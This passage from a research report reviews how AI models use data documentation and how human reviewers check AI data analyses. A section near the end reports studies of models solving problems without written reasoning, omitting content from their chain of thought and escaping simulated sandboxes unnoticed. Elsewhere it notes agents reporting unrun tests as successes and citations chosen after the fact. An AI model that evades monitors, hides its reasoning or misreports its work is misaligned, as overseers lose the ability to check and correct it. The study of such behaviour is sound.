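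The definitions helped only with questions about fees, the subject they covered. On other hard questions, they had no clear advantage over the manual, and GPT-5.6 did best with the schema alone. Ye also ran GLM a second time under nearly identical conditions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but 94 of 401 answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. An auditor who reruns a question therefore can't assume she will get the same answer as the first user.

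Ye also turned the written formulas into fixed calculations stored in the database. These gave the right answer to all 176 questions they covered, while models that wrote the calculation from the definitions got between 61% and 95% of the same questions right. But fixed calculations cover only the questions somebody foresaw, which in this case were 53% of the hard ones.

### BIRD and its hints

BIRD, the database-querying test in which Xu and colleagues found two valid readings for 79 questions, compared results with and without written definitions in 2023. Each question came with a short hint, called evidence, such as the meaning of a code or the formula for a ratio. GPT-4 answered 34.88% of the questions correctly without hints and 54.89% with them, as Rumiantsau and Fokeev recount. Human experts improved by about as much, from 72.37% to 92.96%, so people needed the information too.

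Later work makes the result harder to apply to ordinary documentation. *SEED* (2025) points out that much of the information in BIRD's hints could be worked out from the database's own descriptions and values. *DIVER* (2026) finds that the hints overlap heavily with the correct queries and that models do substantially worse without them. BIRD's experts wrote each hint for a specific question, while a company's definitions have to serve questions that nobody has asked yet.

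Even a good hint may have no effect. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes models that used the interpretation the hint was meant to rule out.

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered 72.9% of 1,515 BIRD questions correctly. The study also tested an automatic score meant to pick out reliable answers. Answers that passed were right 77.9% of the time, only five points above the model's overall accuracy. The score also held back 35.7% of the correct answers, so it would not have saved a reviewer much work.

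Vague questions remain a problem even for better models. Xu and colleagues tested four current models on BIRD questions set aside for that purpose. The models got 49% to 74% right with BIRD's wording, and 96% to 100% right when an exact description of the reference query replaced the question. That description contains every step, which no codebook would, so the gap is an upper limit on what better wording could achieve. Still, the models could write nearly all the queries when told exactly what to calculate.

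### Choices that models leave unstated

The experiments on ambiguous questions give the most direct evidence about hidden misinterpretation. Saparina and Lapata noted in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) that models typically choose one reading when a question has several. Xu and colleagues tested whether this happens because models can't work out the other reading. They took the questions for which a model had calculated both readings correctly when asked for each separately, and counted how often it gave both when the question was left open.

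| Model | Gave both readings |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

The models were asked in the prompt for any other supported reading. Each company's larger model did two to three times as well as its smaller one.

Some choices are much harder to notice than others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both readings in 68% of cases where the choice was how to average, but in only one of 22 cases that involved a tie. One BIRD question is "Who is the tallest superhero?" Two heroes share the top height, but the official answer gives only one, and a user who gets one name has no reason to suspect that there is another.

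Users also can't learn a model's habits and correct for them, because the habits differ between sets of questions. In the questions that Xu and colleagues wrote about ties and counting, when a model's answer matched one of the two readings, it was usually the one that benchmark authors prefer. On BIRD's own questions about ties and counting, it was more often the other reading.

Asking for an explanation does help. In 55 of the tests, the researchers asked each model five times for only the SQL. No model produced both readings across its five attempts in more than 14 of those tests. When the prompt asked for assumptions and alternatives, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both readings in 34 tests with a single response to each. Repeating a question and comparing the answers is therefore a poor way to find an unstated choice, because the model tends to make the same choice each time.

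It helps further to have the model first list the possible readings of a request in a separate step, then answer each one in a new call. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both readings for 64 of 111 open requests when it did everything in one call, and for 78 with the separate step. GPT-6 Sol went from 47 to 62. Neither model became less accurate on clear requests.

Some commercial assistants instead ask the user what she means. In simulated conversations, showing all the readings at once took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking. However, the simulated user always recognised the intended reading, and StatGPT's question about Japanese government debt suggests that a real user may not.

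Clarifying a question can also introduce a new error, because many systems rewrite the request after the user chooses an interpretation. Xu and colleagues found that models got 80.7% of queries right when the system kept the original wording and added the user's choice as one sentence. When a model rewrote the request, accuracy was 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points lower. The rewritten version usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, such as a formula or a column, and a user who has just corrected one misreading is probably not looking for another error.

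None of these experiments compared how often models disclose their choices with and without a company's definitions. Definitions should leave fewer choices to the model, but they settle only the ones their writers foresaw. For example, a semantic layer usually defines the formula for revenue but seldom covers what to do when two customers tie for first place.

Definitions could also make models less likely to report their choices. In the tests where the user's wording settled the choice, the models almost never mentioned the choice, which is reasonable because the user had written the wording. But a user who asks about "sales" may not know that the company's document defines it as online sales. Because the definition settles the choice, the model may return a figure for online sales without comment. A user who wanted all sales would then get the wrong number, even though the answer matches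 the definition and would pass an accuracy test. Showing the definition next to the figure, as StatGPT could show its filters, would help too.

### When more documentation doesn't help

*MCI-SQL* (2026) found that adding facts such as counts of rows and empty values to an already full description made a model's queries somewhat less accurate. It barely changed which columns the model selected.

Studies of coding agents have had similar results. Many software projects now have an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells an agent how to build and test the program and which conventions to follow. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 438 programming tasks. Files written by the project's developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points and files written by a model lowered it slightly, but neither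 change was statistically significant. The agents followed the instructions, did more testing and exploring, and cost over 20% more to run with the model-written files. The developers' files did significantly better than the models' files, which is a reason for agencies and companies to be cautious about letting a model write their documentation.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with two agents. But with only 17 tasks, the study would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents failed because of how they designed or wrote the code, not because they lacked a fact about the project. The context file did change one agent's behaviour in a project where it included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full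 suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it.

These results are consistent with the gains with databases. Documentation seems to help most when it contains information the model could not have found itself. A coding agent can usually learn a project's conventions by reading the code, so a file that repeats them adds little. But a model can't learn from a table of orders whether the company counts revenue on the order date or the shipping date.

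### When the documentation is out of date

AI models can do worse with a wrong rule than with no rule. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which coding agents chose between a better and a worse way to write a piece of code. The agents always chose the better way when a written standard recommended it, chose it in 33% of cases when there was no standard, and never chose it when the standard recommended the worse way.

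Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three real instructions that had become outdated. One was a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed, which agents used in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its own work ran no tests, and the system often reported this as a success. The agents usually recovered and fixed the bug, so measuring only task success would not have revealed the problem. None of them corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would have made the same mistake.

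In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the working code used another. For instance, the file might specify decimal numbers for amounts of money while the code stored whole cents.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the outdated file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
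| Runs in which the final reply mentioned the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Choices that followed the code after one added sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |

The two agents followed the outdated file at similar rates, but Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its replies nearly every time. Codex CLI usually didn't, so a person would have had to compare the file with the code to find it. Tests of the finished code caught only part of the problem. They failed in 17 of the Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code and passed in every other run, but the agents mostly followed the outdated file even when the tests passed.

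Xu and Wu think the agents followed the file because the model receives it as an instruction, while it receives the code as tool output, which models learn to treat as less authoritative. They added a sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the file and to report every inconsistency. With that sentence, both agents reported conflicts in every run.

A model may likewise trust a definition in its prompt over data that a tool returns, though nobody seems to have tested this. The remedy would also be harder to apply than in the coding projects, where the agent could see that the code contradicted the file. If the invented shop decided in April to count revenue on the order date and nobody updated the definition, the table would still have both dates, and a query that used the shipping date would still work. The data wouldn't contradict the old definition,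 so the model would have no conflict to report. An auditor who relied on the same document would approve the answer. She could catch the mistake only if the definition included a date and the name of someone to ask.

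## People checking data analyses made by AI

A reviewer can check an answer against a correct definition, but she still has to notice the mistake. In experiments, people who review AI analyses miss many errors, even when researchers warn them to expect some. Showing code and clearly separated steps has helped in some cases, and marking the wrong claims in red helped most. Other aids mainly made reviewers more confident. None of these experiments compared reviewers with and without the model's documentation, so the evidence for sharing documentation between models and people is indirect.

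### Two early studies of analysts

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a large software company review answers from Code Interpreter, ChatGPT's early tool for data analysis. Eight of the ten answers in the study were wrong. The reviewers had the code, a plain-language explanation, the original data and a table for each intermediate step. They also had a description of the dataset and every column. The AI had not received this description.

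One question was how many items bought in November were returned. The AI added up the quantities when it should have counted distinct products. One reviewer worked out from the AI's explanation and code what the result should look like, saw that it matched, and approved the wrong answer.

Gu and colleagues don't report how many errors people found, but their records of the 52 reviews allow a rough count. Reviewers noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 reviews of wrong analyses and in 6 of the 13 reviews of correct ones. The problem they noticed may not have been the actual error, so they could have found the error in fewer than 28 of the 39 reviews. Each person had about 40 minutes for all their reviews, or roughly 17 minutes per review.

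*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people check an AI's analysis better when they can edit its parts. Eighteen experienced Python users did two tasks with each of three tools, all running on GPT-4 Turbo. One was an ordinary chat, another listed the AI's assumptions and whole plan before writing code, and the third worked through the analysis one step at a time. The researchers chose tasks that the AI always got wrong at first.

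| | Chat | Whole plan first | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Times someone called a task finished with an error left in it | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Average time per task | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |

The differences in missed errors and time are not statistically significant, but participants rated both editable tools as significantly easier to check and felt more in control with them. Although the drop in missed errors from 13 to 8 may be real, the study has much better evidence that people felt able to check the analyses than that they found more errors.

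### Checking the code

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) compared ten people who wrote SQL queries by hand with ten who could start from queries written by GPT-4o. All twenty knew SQL. Each person answered 12 questions, and every question came with a hint that defined its terms.

| | Queries from the AI | Queries written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
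| Wrong answers that looked plausible | 34 | 26 |
| Average time per question | 7.0 minutes | 10.5 minutes |

The AI group took about a third less time. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and part of it came from one participant whose AI tool timed out on 11 questions. Without that person, the AI group's score was 50%. More than a quarter of the AI group's final answers were wrong but looked plausible, even though the query was always on the screen.

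One question was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten people with the AI submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors such as Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. A list of the names would have made the mistake obvious, but the query returned only a number. The hint did not prevent this error, though the study can't show how much hints help in general because both groups had them.

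Programmers have similar trouble with code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output could be correct, visibly broken, or wrong with no sign of failure. They were often highly confident when they missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

### Plain-language steps

Many people who ask AI about data can't read code. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language accounts of eight analyses by Llama 3.1 70B. Every analysis had at least one flaw. Each task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. The group still did not reliably catch any of the flaws, and every participant missed some that could have led to a bad business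 decision.

In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten reviewers noticed. In a second survey of 18 new participants, eight of nine noticed when the account was divided into clear steps, but only four of nine noticed when each step also came with two alternative methods.

Clear steps probably make an obvious gap easier to see, but the rise from five in ten to eight in nine could be chance because the groups were so small. Steps alone made little difference to whether people saw other flaws. The alternatives helped on four of the eight tasks, perhaps by making people think harder, but seemed to distract them on others. Some of the reviewers' objections were also wrong. For example, one participant wanted more data for testing the model than for building it.

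### Intermediate tables and value counts

Reviewers in the study by Gu and colleagues usually started with the AI's explanation or code, and often turned to the data when something seemed wrong. They could see some errors in the data that were not apparent from the explanation. For example, when the AI was asked for the five best-rated Nivea products, it left out the brand "Nivea Men", and reviewers spotted that name in the tables.

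A participant in the study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues looked at the counts of each value in a genre column and found "Unknown", which the AI had treated as a real genre. The counts in a codebook could help a reviewer find a missing-value code in the same way.

Everyone in both studies could look at intermediate data, so these are individual cases. Ipeirotis and Zheng summarise a more informative comparison of three query tools. People completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, which combines plain-language explanations, visual highlights and direct editing. They completed 67% with DIY, which shows the result of each part of a query on a small sample of data, and 56% with MISP, which asks follow-up questions. In this case, people were also more confident with the tools that helped them more. The comparison doesn't show how much the sample results helped by themselves.

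### Stated assumptions

A model that states its assumptions gives reviewers something specific to disagree with. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that answers questions by browsing websites. This isn't data analysis, but the reviewers similarly had to decide whether an answer followed from the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology company judged four answers with the ordinary record of the agent's steps and four with an added list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the published averages.

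| | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught each error about 40 seconds faster with the list, but they didn't catch more errors. They made two more correct judgements with it, both because they no longer rejected a correct answer. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer with the list than without it. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in detection, and the size of the effect on confidence is also uncertain.

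A weakness in the list could explain much of this. The list followed the agent's own account, so reviewers were mostly comparing the agent's answer with that account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick.

People may also ignore an assumption that they can't verify. *MUSE* (2026) describes a tool that watches data-science agents and warns the user about likely mistakes. Unverified assumptions about the data's structure and meaning made up 56% of the agents' recurring mistakes. But users revised the analysis after only two of the warnings about interpretation, and asked about one other warning. They were more likely to act when a warning came with an obvious fix. A definition from the codebook could provide that fix, for example by confirming that 99 means "No answer".

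### Links from a claim to its calculation

Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested another aid in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. It lets a reader point at a number and see the filters and calculations behind it. Ninety people whose work involved data analysis rated ten claims about visits to a shopping website, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the claims were wrong. A third of the participants saw only the claims, a third also saw the code and its output, and a third saw the linked steps with errors marked in red. Sessions averaged 24 minutes.

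| Average rating | Claims only | Code | Linked steps, errors in red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Difference | −0.52 | 2.37 | 4.96 |

When given no explanation, people found the wrong claims slightly more believable than the correct ones. Seeing code helped considerably, even though more than half of the people who saw it were beginners or had never written any. On average, people who saw code were undecided about the wrong claims.

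The linked steps had a much larger effect, but the red marks told people where the errors were. The result therefore shows that people believed a correct warning, not that they could find an error by themselves. In practice, a second AI agent would make the marks, and it might misread the same thing as the first.

An earlier experiment by Law and colleagues used the links without red marks. The links raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55. Because all ten claims were correct, this could mean that people understood the evidence, or just that they trusted a claim more when it came with evidence.

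Two of the four wrong claims misstated a correct result, for example by turning "1,844 times" into "over 2,000 times". In the other two, the analysis lacked a filter. None of the errors involved the meaning of the data, such as a misread missing-value code. Linked steps would not expose a misread code to anyone without the codebook.

### The case for giving reviewers the same documentation

To catch a misreading, a reviewer needs to know both how the model read the data and how it should have read them. The code, steps and links examined in the studies mostly show how the model read the data. Documentation can explain how the data should be read, without relying on the model's own account.

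In one task from the study by Gu and colleagues, for example, the AI had to find which hotels had fallen in a ranking since 2021. It stated its assumption that a column called "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year, but the column was only a flag. Five of the six reviewers noticed a possible problem, and at least two traced it to the AI's reading of a column. Without the column's description, a reviewer would have had only its name, which fits the AI's reading.

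Gu and colleagues observed that people often noticed errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions about the data. All the reviewers also had the data descriptions, so the study doesn't show how much each helped. The two probably work best together, because a reviewer who sees the assumption "2021 is the rank in 2021" next to the real definition can find the mistake in seconds.

Reviewers without documentation may not realise that they need it. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), when an AI system's explanation lacked information that people wanted, they rarely concluded that it was missing. Instead, they made plausible assumptions and reasoned from them. A reviewer who sees 99 in a column of weekly hours might similarly assume that some people work very long weeks.

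Documentation could also give reviewers knowledge that neither the model nor the code contains. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) examined 271 issues with data analyses that human reviewers had raised and all four AI reviewers had missed. Fifteen of them required knowledge of the subject or the data. In one example, an analysis used share prices without adjusting for splits. When a company splits each $100 share into two $50 shares, investors lose nothing, but the unadjusted prices show a 50% loss. With one line in the documentation, any reviewer would know to check for this. But most of the 271 issues were about argument, interpretation or presentation, and a codebook would not have helped with those.

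### Why it might not work

Reviewers may not open the documentation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants did not read every explanation in detail, contrary to its initial assumption. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues sometimes looked at only one of several screenshots that supported a claim. These people were in an experiment about checking, so people at work would probably look at even less.

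Length is another obstacle. The documentation for a LongDA question averages about 200,000 words, which would take more than 13 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers can search it, but they have to know what to search for. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) asked people to rate the usefulness of passages that supported an AI's answer. Passages chosen to explain that particular answer scored 4.75 out of 5, while passages from ordinary retrieval scored 3.1. Participants also found long passages hard to interpret. The ratings don't show how many errors people found, but they suggest that a short, relevant extract is a better aid than the full document.

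If an extract shows only the entries for the columns that the model used, a reviewer can spot a wrong column or a misread code, but she can't see what the model left out, such as a survey weight. People are also poor at noticing omissions. Virk and Liu found that reviewers flagged faulty logic more often than missing elements. Most missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, although they worked in marketing. An extract should therefore also include requirements that apply to the whole dataset, such as "Use the examination weight for any analysis of BMI."

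The evidence on whether citations lower vigilance is mixed. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies justified approving a wrong answer by pointing to the evidence on the screen. One worried that an agent's citations lead people down the agent's own path and away from other sources. But Kim and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Law and colleagues, found that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. Their questions were about general facts, which the source often states directly. A link to a codebook, however, like a chatbot's link to the PLACES website, doesn't show that the model used the data correctly.

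People and models may also need different formats. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people judged a model's reasoning most accurately when they saw it as an interactive diagram rather than ordinary text. Several business users in Virk and Liu's surveys wanted charts and concrete figures instead of descriptions of methods. But the difference is mostly in display, because software can generate versions for both people and models from one structured record, as with the youth unemployment figure for Thailand.

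These objections don't undermine the basic argument that a reviewer needs a standard independent of the model. But they suggest that publishing a codebook for models and expecting people to consult it would achieve little. The documentation is more likely to help if the relevant definition appears next to the model's stated interpretation.

### The missing experiment

The studies above vary the code, the explanation or the interface, but not the reviewer's access to documentation. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), for instance, compares 16 people's debugging with and without help from a model. The simple test agencies could run on their own wrong answers would give one group both the metadata and the model's query, so it couldn't separate the effects of the two. A better experiment would show everyone the question, answer, query and data, and vary only the documentation.

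| Group | Documentation | What the group would test |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | How many errors people find from the answer and query |
| B | Everything the model had | Whether access to the same documents helps |
| C | The relevant entries, next to each claim | Whether a short extract helps more than the full set |

The errors should be hidden misinterpretations, such as including a missing-value code in an average, using the wrong survey weight, or reporting net debt in place of gross debt. Each question needs a correct and a wrong version of the answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) is a good model because it rotates the wrong versions among participants, so an unusually easy question can't favour one group. Participants also have to identify the step that contains the error, which separates detection from lucky guesses.

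Researchers should count false alarms as well as the errors people catch. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong. One group catches 6 of the errors and rejects 9 correct answers, while another catches 7 but rejects 36 correct answers. The second group's checking is far less useful, even though it catches one more error.

The experiment would need more people than most of these studies had. If documentation raised detection from 40% to 60%, a standard calculation gives the number of wrong answers that each group must judge for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result:

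n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94.

This assumes that the judgements are independent. If each person judges six wrong answers and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.2, the number of judgements needed per group doubles (1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2) to 188, which requires about 32 people. Detecting a smaller effect would require many more.

A few of the wrong answers should contain errors that the documentation can't reveal, because it doesn't cover the relevant point or contains the same mistake. If groups B and C approve these answers more often or more confidently than group A, the documentation has made them less vigilant.

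Such an experiment would measure the chance that a check succeeds, which is d in the formula for uncaught errors. It would not measure how often people check, because the researchers would have asked them to. Measuring that would require a trial in an ordinary workplace, with the documentation one click away and a log of who opened it. Researchers should log wrong answers that looked odd separately from those that looked normal.

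## What an answer's record proves about how the model used the documentation

A reviewer who has the codebook knows how the model should have read the data. To find out how the model did read it, she needs records of its work, which may include a log of the documents and data it fetched, the query or code that ran, the citations in the answer, and the model's written reasoning. The query is usually the best evidence of how the model read the data. Citations and written reasoning are easier to follow, but they may not reflect how the model worked.

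### Four records of one average

The invented survey at the beginning of this report has weekly hours of 35, 40, 38, 38 and 99, and its codebook defines 99 as "not known". Suppose a model correctly reports an average of 37.75 hours and the auditor has every record.

| Record | What it contains | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The codebook entry for hours and the five rows | The definition reached the model | Whether the model applied it |
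| Query | An average of all rows where hours are not 99 | The calculation left out the 99 | Why the model left it out |
| Citation | A link to the codebook entry | A reader can compare the entry with the answer | Whether the model relied on the entry |
| Written reasoning | "99 means not known, so I leave it out" | The model wrote this explanation | Whether the explanation is complete and true |

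A log is better evidence that the model did not use a documentation entry than that it did. If no reply from the server contained the entry for 99, the model must have relied on its training or guessed. But the model may disregard an entry it receives. In the British cohort study, the weakest model had the right missing-value code in its prompt and wrote a different one.

The chatbot application's copy of the prompt is better evidence of what the model received than the log of an MCP server the model called. The server can record what it sent, but the application may shorten a long reply before the model receives it. A log that contains only document names is much less useful, because the auditor can't tell whether the model received the page with the definition.

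The query shows whether the calculation followed the definition. Here are three conditions the model could have put in it:

| Condition in the query | Result | How the query treats 99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | As 99 hours of work |
| `WHERE hours <> 99` | 37.75 | As a code to leave out |
| `WHERE hours < 80` | 37.75 | As a number too high to believe |

The last two queries give the same average, so nobody could tell from the answer which one was run. If next year's file includes someone who really works 85 hours, the third query will wrongly drop that person. An auditor who reads the query can see this in advance.

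Even the right query doesn't show that the model got the rule from the codebook, because it may have left out the 99 by default. Where the rule came from hardly matters for this one average, but it is very important to an agency that wants to know whether its codebook works.

The auditor also has to connect the query to the figure in the answer. An agent may run a dozen queries and report the result of one, or change a number when it writes the final text. *An honest reflection on the integration of LLMs into open data portals* (2026), from the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data, describes a chatbot that gave the total of a list of numbers as 42 instead of 41. The log would contain the correct numbers, so an auditor would find the mistake only by comparing them with the answer.

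### Citations to sources the model may not have used

A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls it faithful only if the model relied on the source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) similarly requires the document to have causally influenced the statement. A citation would be correct but unfaithful if, for example, a model wrote from memory that 99 means "No answer", then looked for a codebook page that fit and cited it.

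Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control.

1. The model got a question and five passages. It had to end every sentence of its answer with one citation.
2. The researchers copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer and added them to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it.
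3. They ran the question again and recorded whether the model now cited the altered passage for the same statement.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model then gave the same answer but cited the television episode, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

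| Set of questions | Source of the passages | Statements tested | Citation moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 64 (14.8%) |
| NQ | Wikipedia | 371 | 52 (14.0%) |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 29 (9.1%) |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 864 | 25 (2.9%) |

Khan and Bhuyan put the Wikipedia rate at about one citation in seven. Across the three sets together, the rate is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. These rates are not comparable with the earlier 57%, because the original test counted only cases in which the copied words reappeared in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan found that those words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had added them to a passage.

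A citation may also have moved because the model was following its instructions. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and after the change the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and have not checked by hand how often it applies. The test also can't show that the citations that stayed in place were faithful. The rates may be different for the models most people now use, which are far stronger than the 7-billion-parameter model tested.

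Training with rewards for correct answers did not significantly lower the rate of moved citations in any of the three search agents Khan and Bhuyan tested, and one agent was significantly worse on one set of questions. Other researchers had trained all three agents from the same model. The study could probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but not one of two or three.

Nobody seems to have run this test on codebooks. The problem could be worse there, because codebooks repeat the same phrases for many variables. If a model chooses citations partly by matching words, it could easily cite the household income entry for a family income figure, and a reader who followed the link would find a definition that looks right.

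A correct citation leads an auditor to the definition she needs, whether or not the model used that definition. But she can't treat the citation as evidence that the model read the definition and applied it.

### Reasoning that models no longer need to write down

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that developers call a chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring this text for signs of misbehaviour. They also warn that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that developers could lose this source of evidence as they change how they build models.

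In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found signs that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI had warned about this in May. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

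In one of AISI's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the models took.

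Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, although they had difficulty doing this consistently over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models leave things out without being told to.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects it to become harder to monitor models through their written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also able to do more without written reasoning, and later training could make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model.

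A model's written reasoning was probably never a complete record of how it analyzed data. Deciding that 99 means "not known" is a tiny step compared with solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, and a model can easily do it without writing anything down. GPT-5 included pregnant women when it calculated obesity rates and never mentioned the choice. An auditor who finds a wrong interpretation in the reasoning has something useful to investigate, but she learns very little if the reasoning contains no interpretation at all.

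Records kept outside the model are valuable because they don't depend on the model explaining itself. A model can interpret a question without writing down how, but it has to send a query to get a current figure from a database. Ordinary software can save that query, which contains the column, the years and the filters.

A model with the rows in its prompt could average five numbers without running any code, and the log would then contain the data and the answer but no record of the calculation. Models may do this more often as they get better at calculating without writing out the steps. Developers could prevent it by requiring every reported figure to come from a query or a tested function, as Cantabular's system does for census tables.

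Another AISI test shows that a monitor that sees only a model's actions can also miss an escape. The researchers asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all trials, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them (0.45 × 0.36). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

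Misreading a codebook usually involves no concealment, so a model's mistaken queries should be easier to audit than an escape attempt. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes mistakes among the things monitoring should detect. But the monitor needs the codebook as well as the log to detect a misread code.

### Changing one field and running the question again

None of these records shows directly whether the documentation affected the answer. A developer can test this by changing one piece of documentation, keeping the data the same and running the same question again. Structured documentation makes the change easy, because a column's unit is in one labelled field. In a long PDF, the unit might appear in a heading, a footnote and two paragraphs of text, and the developer would have to find every mention.

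Suppose an invented region has three districts, with 412, 655 and 933 in the employment column, which add up to 2,000. A model is asked, "How many people in the region have a job?" The unit field contains "persons" in the original documentation and "thousands of persons" in the altered copy. A model that uses the field should answer 2,000 with the original and 2,000,000 with the altered copy.

| Answer with "persons" | Answer with "thousands of persons" | What the two answers indicate |
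|---|---|---|
| 2,000 people | 2,000,000 people | The answer depends on the unit field |
| 2,000 people | 2,000 people | The unit field had no effect |
| 2,000,000 people | 2,000,000 people | The field had no effect, and the first answer was wrong |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | Nothing, because neither answer has a unit |

An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish the first two rows, because the model answers the original question correctly in both. The same method works for missing-value codes. In the survey of five people, changing the definition of 99 from "not known" to "99 hours or more" should move the average from 37.75 to 50. A model that reports 37.75 both times has treated 99 as missing regardless of the definition.

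One pair of answers isn't enough, because a model can give different answers to the same question, as GLM did in Ye's test. The tester should therefore run both versions many times and calculate

effect of the field = share of new answers after the change − share of new answers without it,

where a "new answer" is the one that the altered field should produce. If the model reports 2,000,000 in 15 of 20 runs with "thousands of persons" and in 1 of 20 runs with "persons", the effect is 75% − 5% = 70 percentage points. In the other five runs with the altered field, the model didn't apply it correctly.

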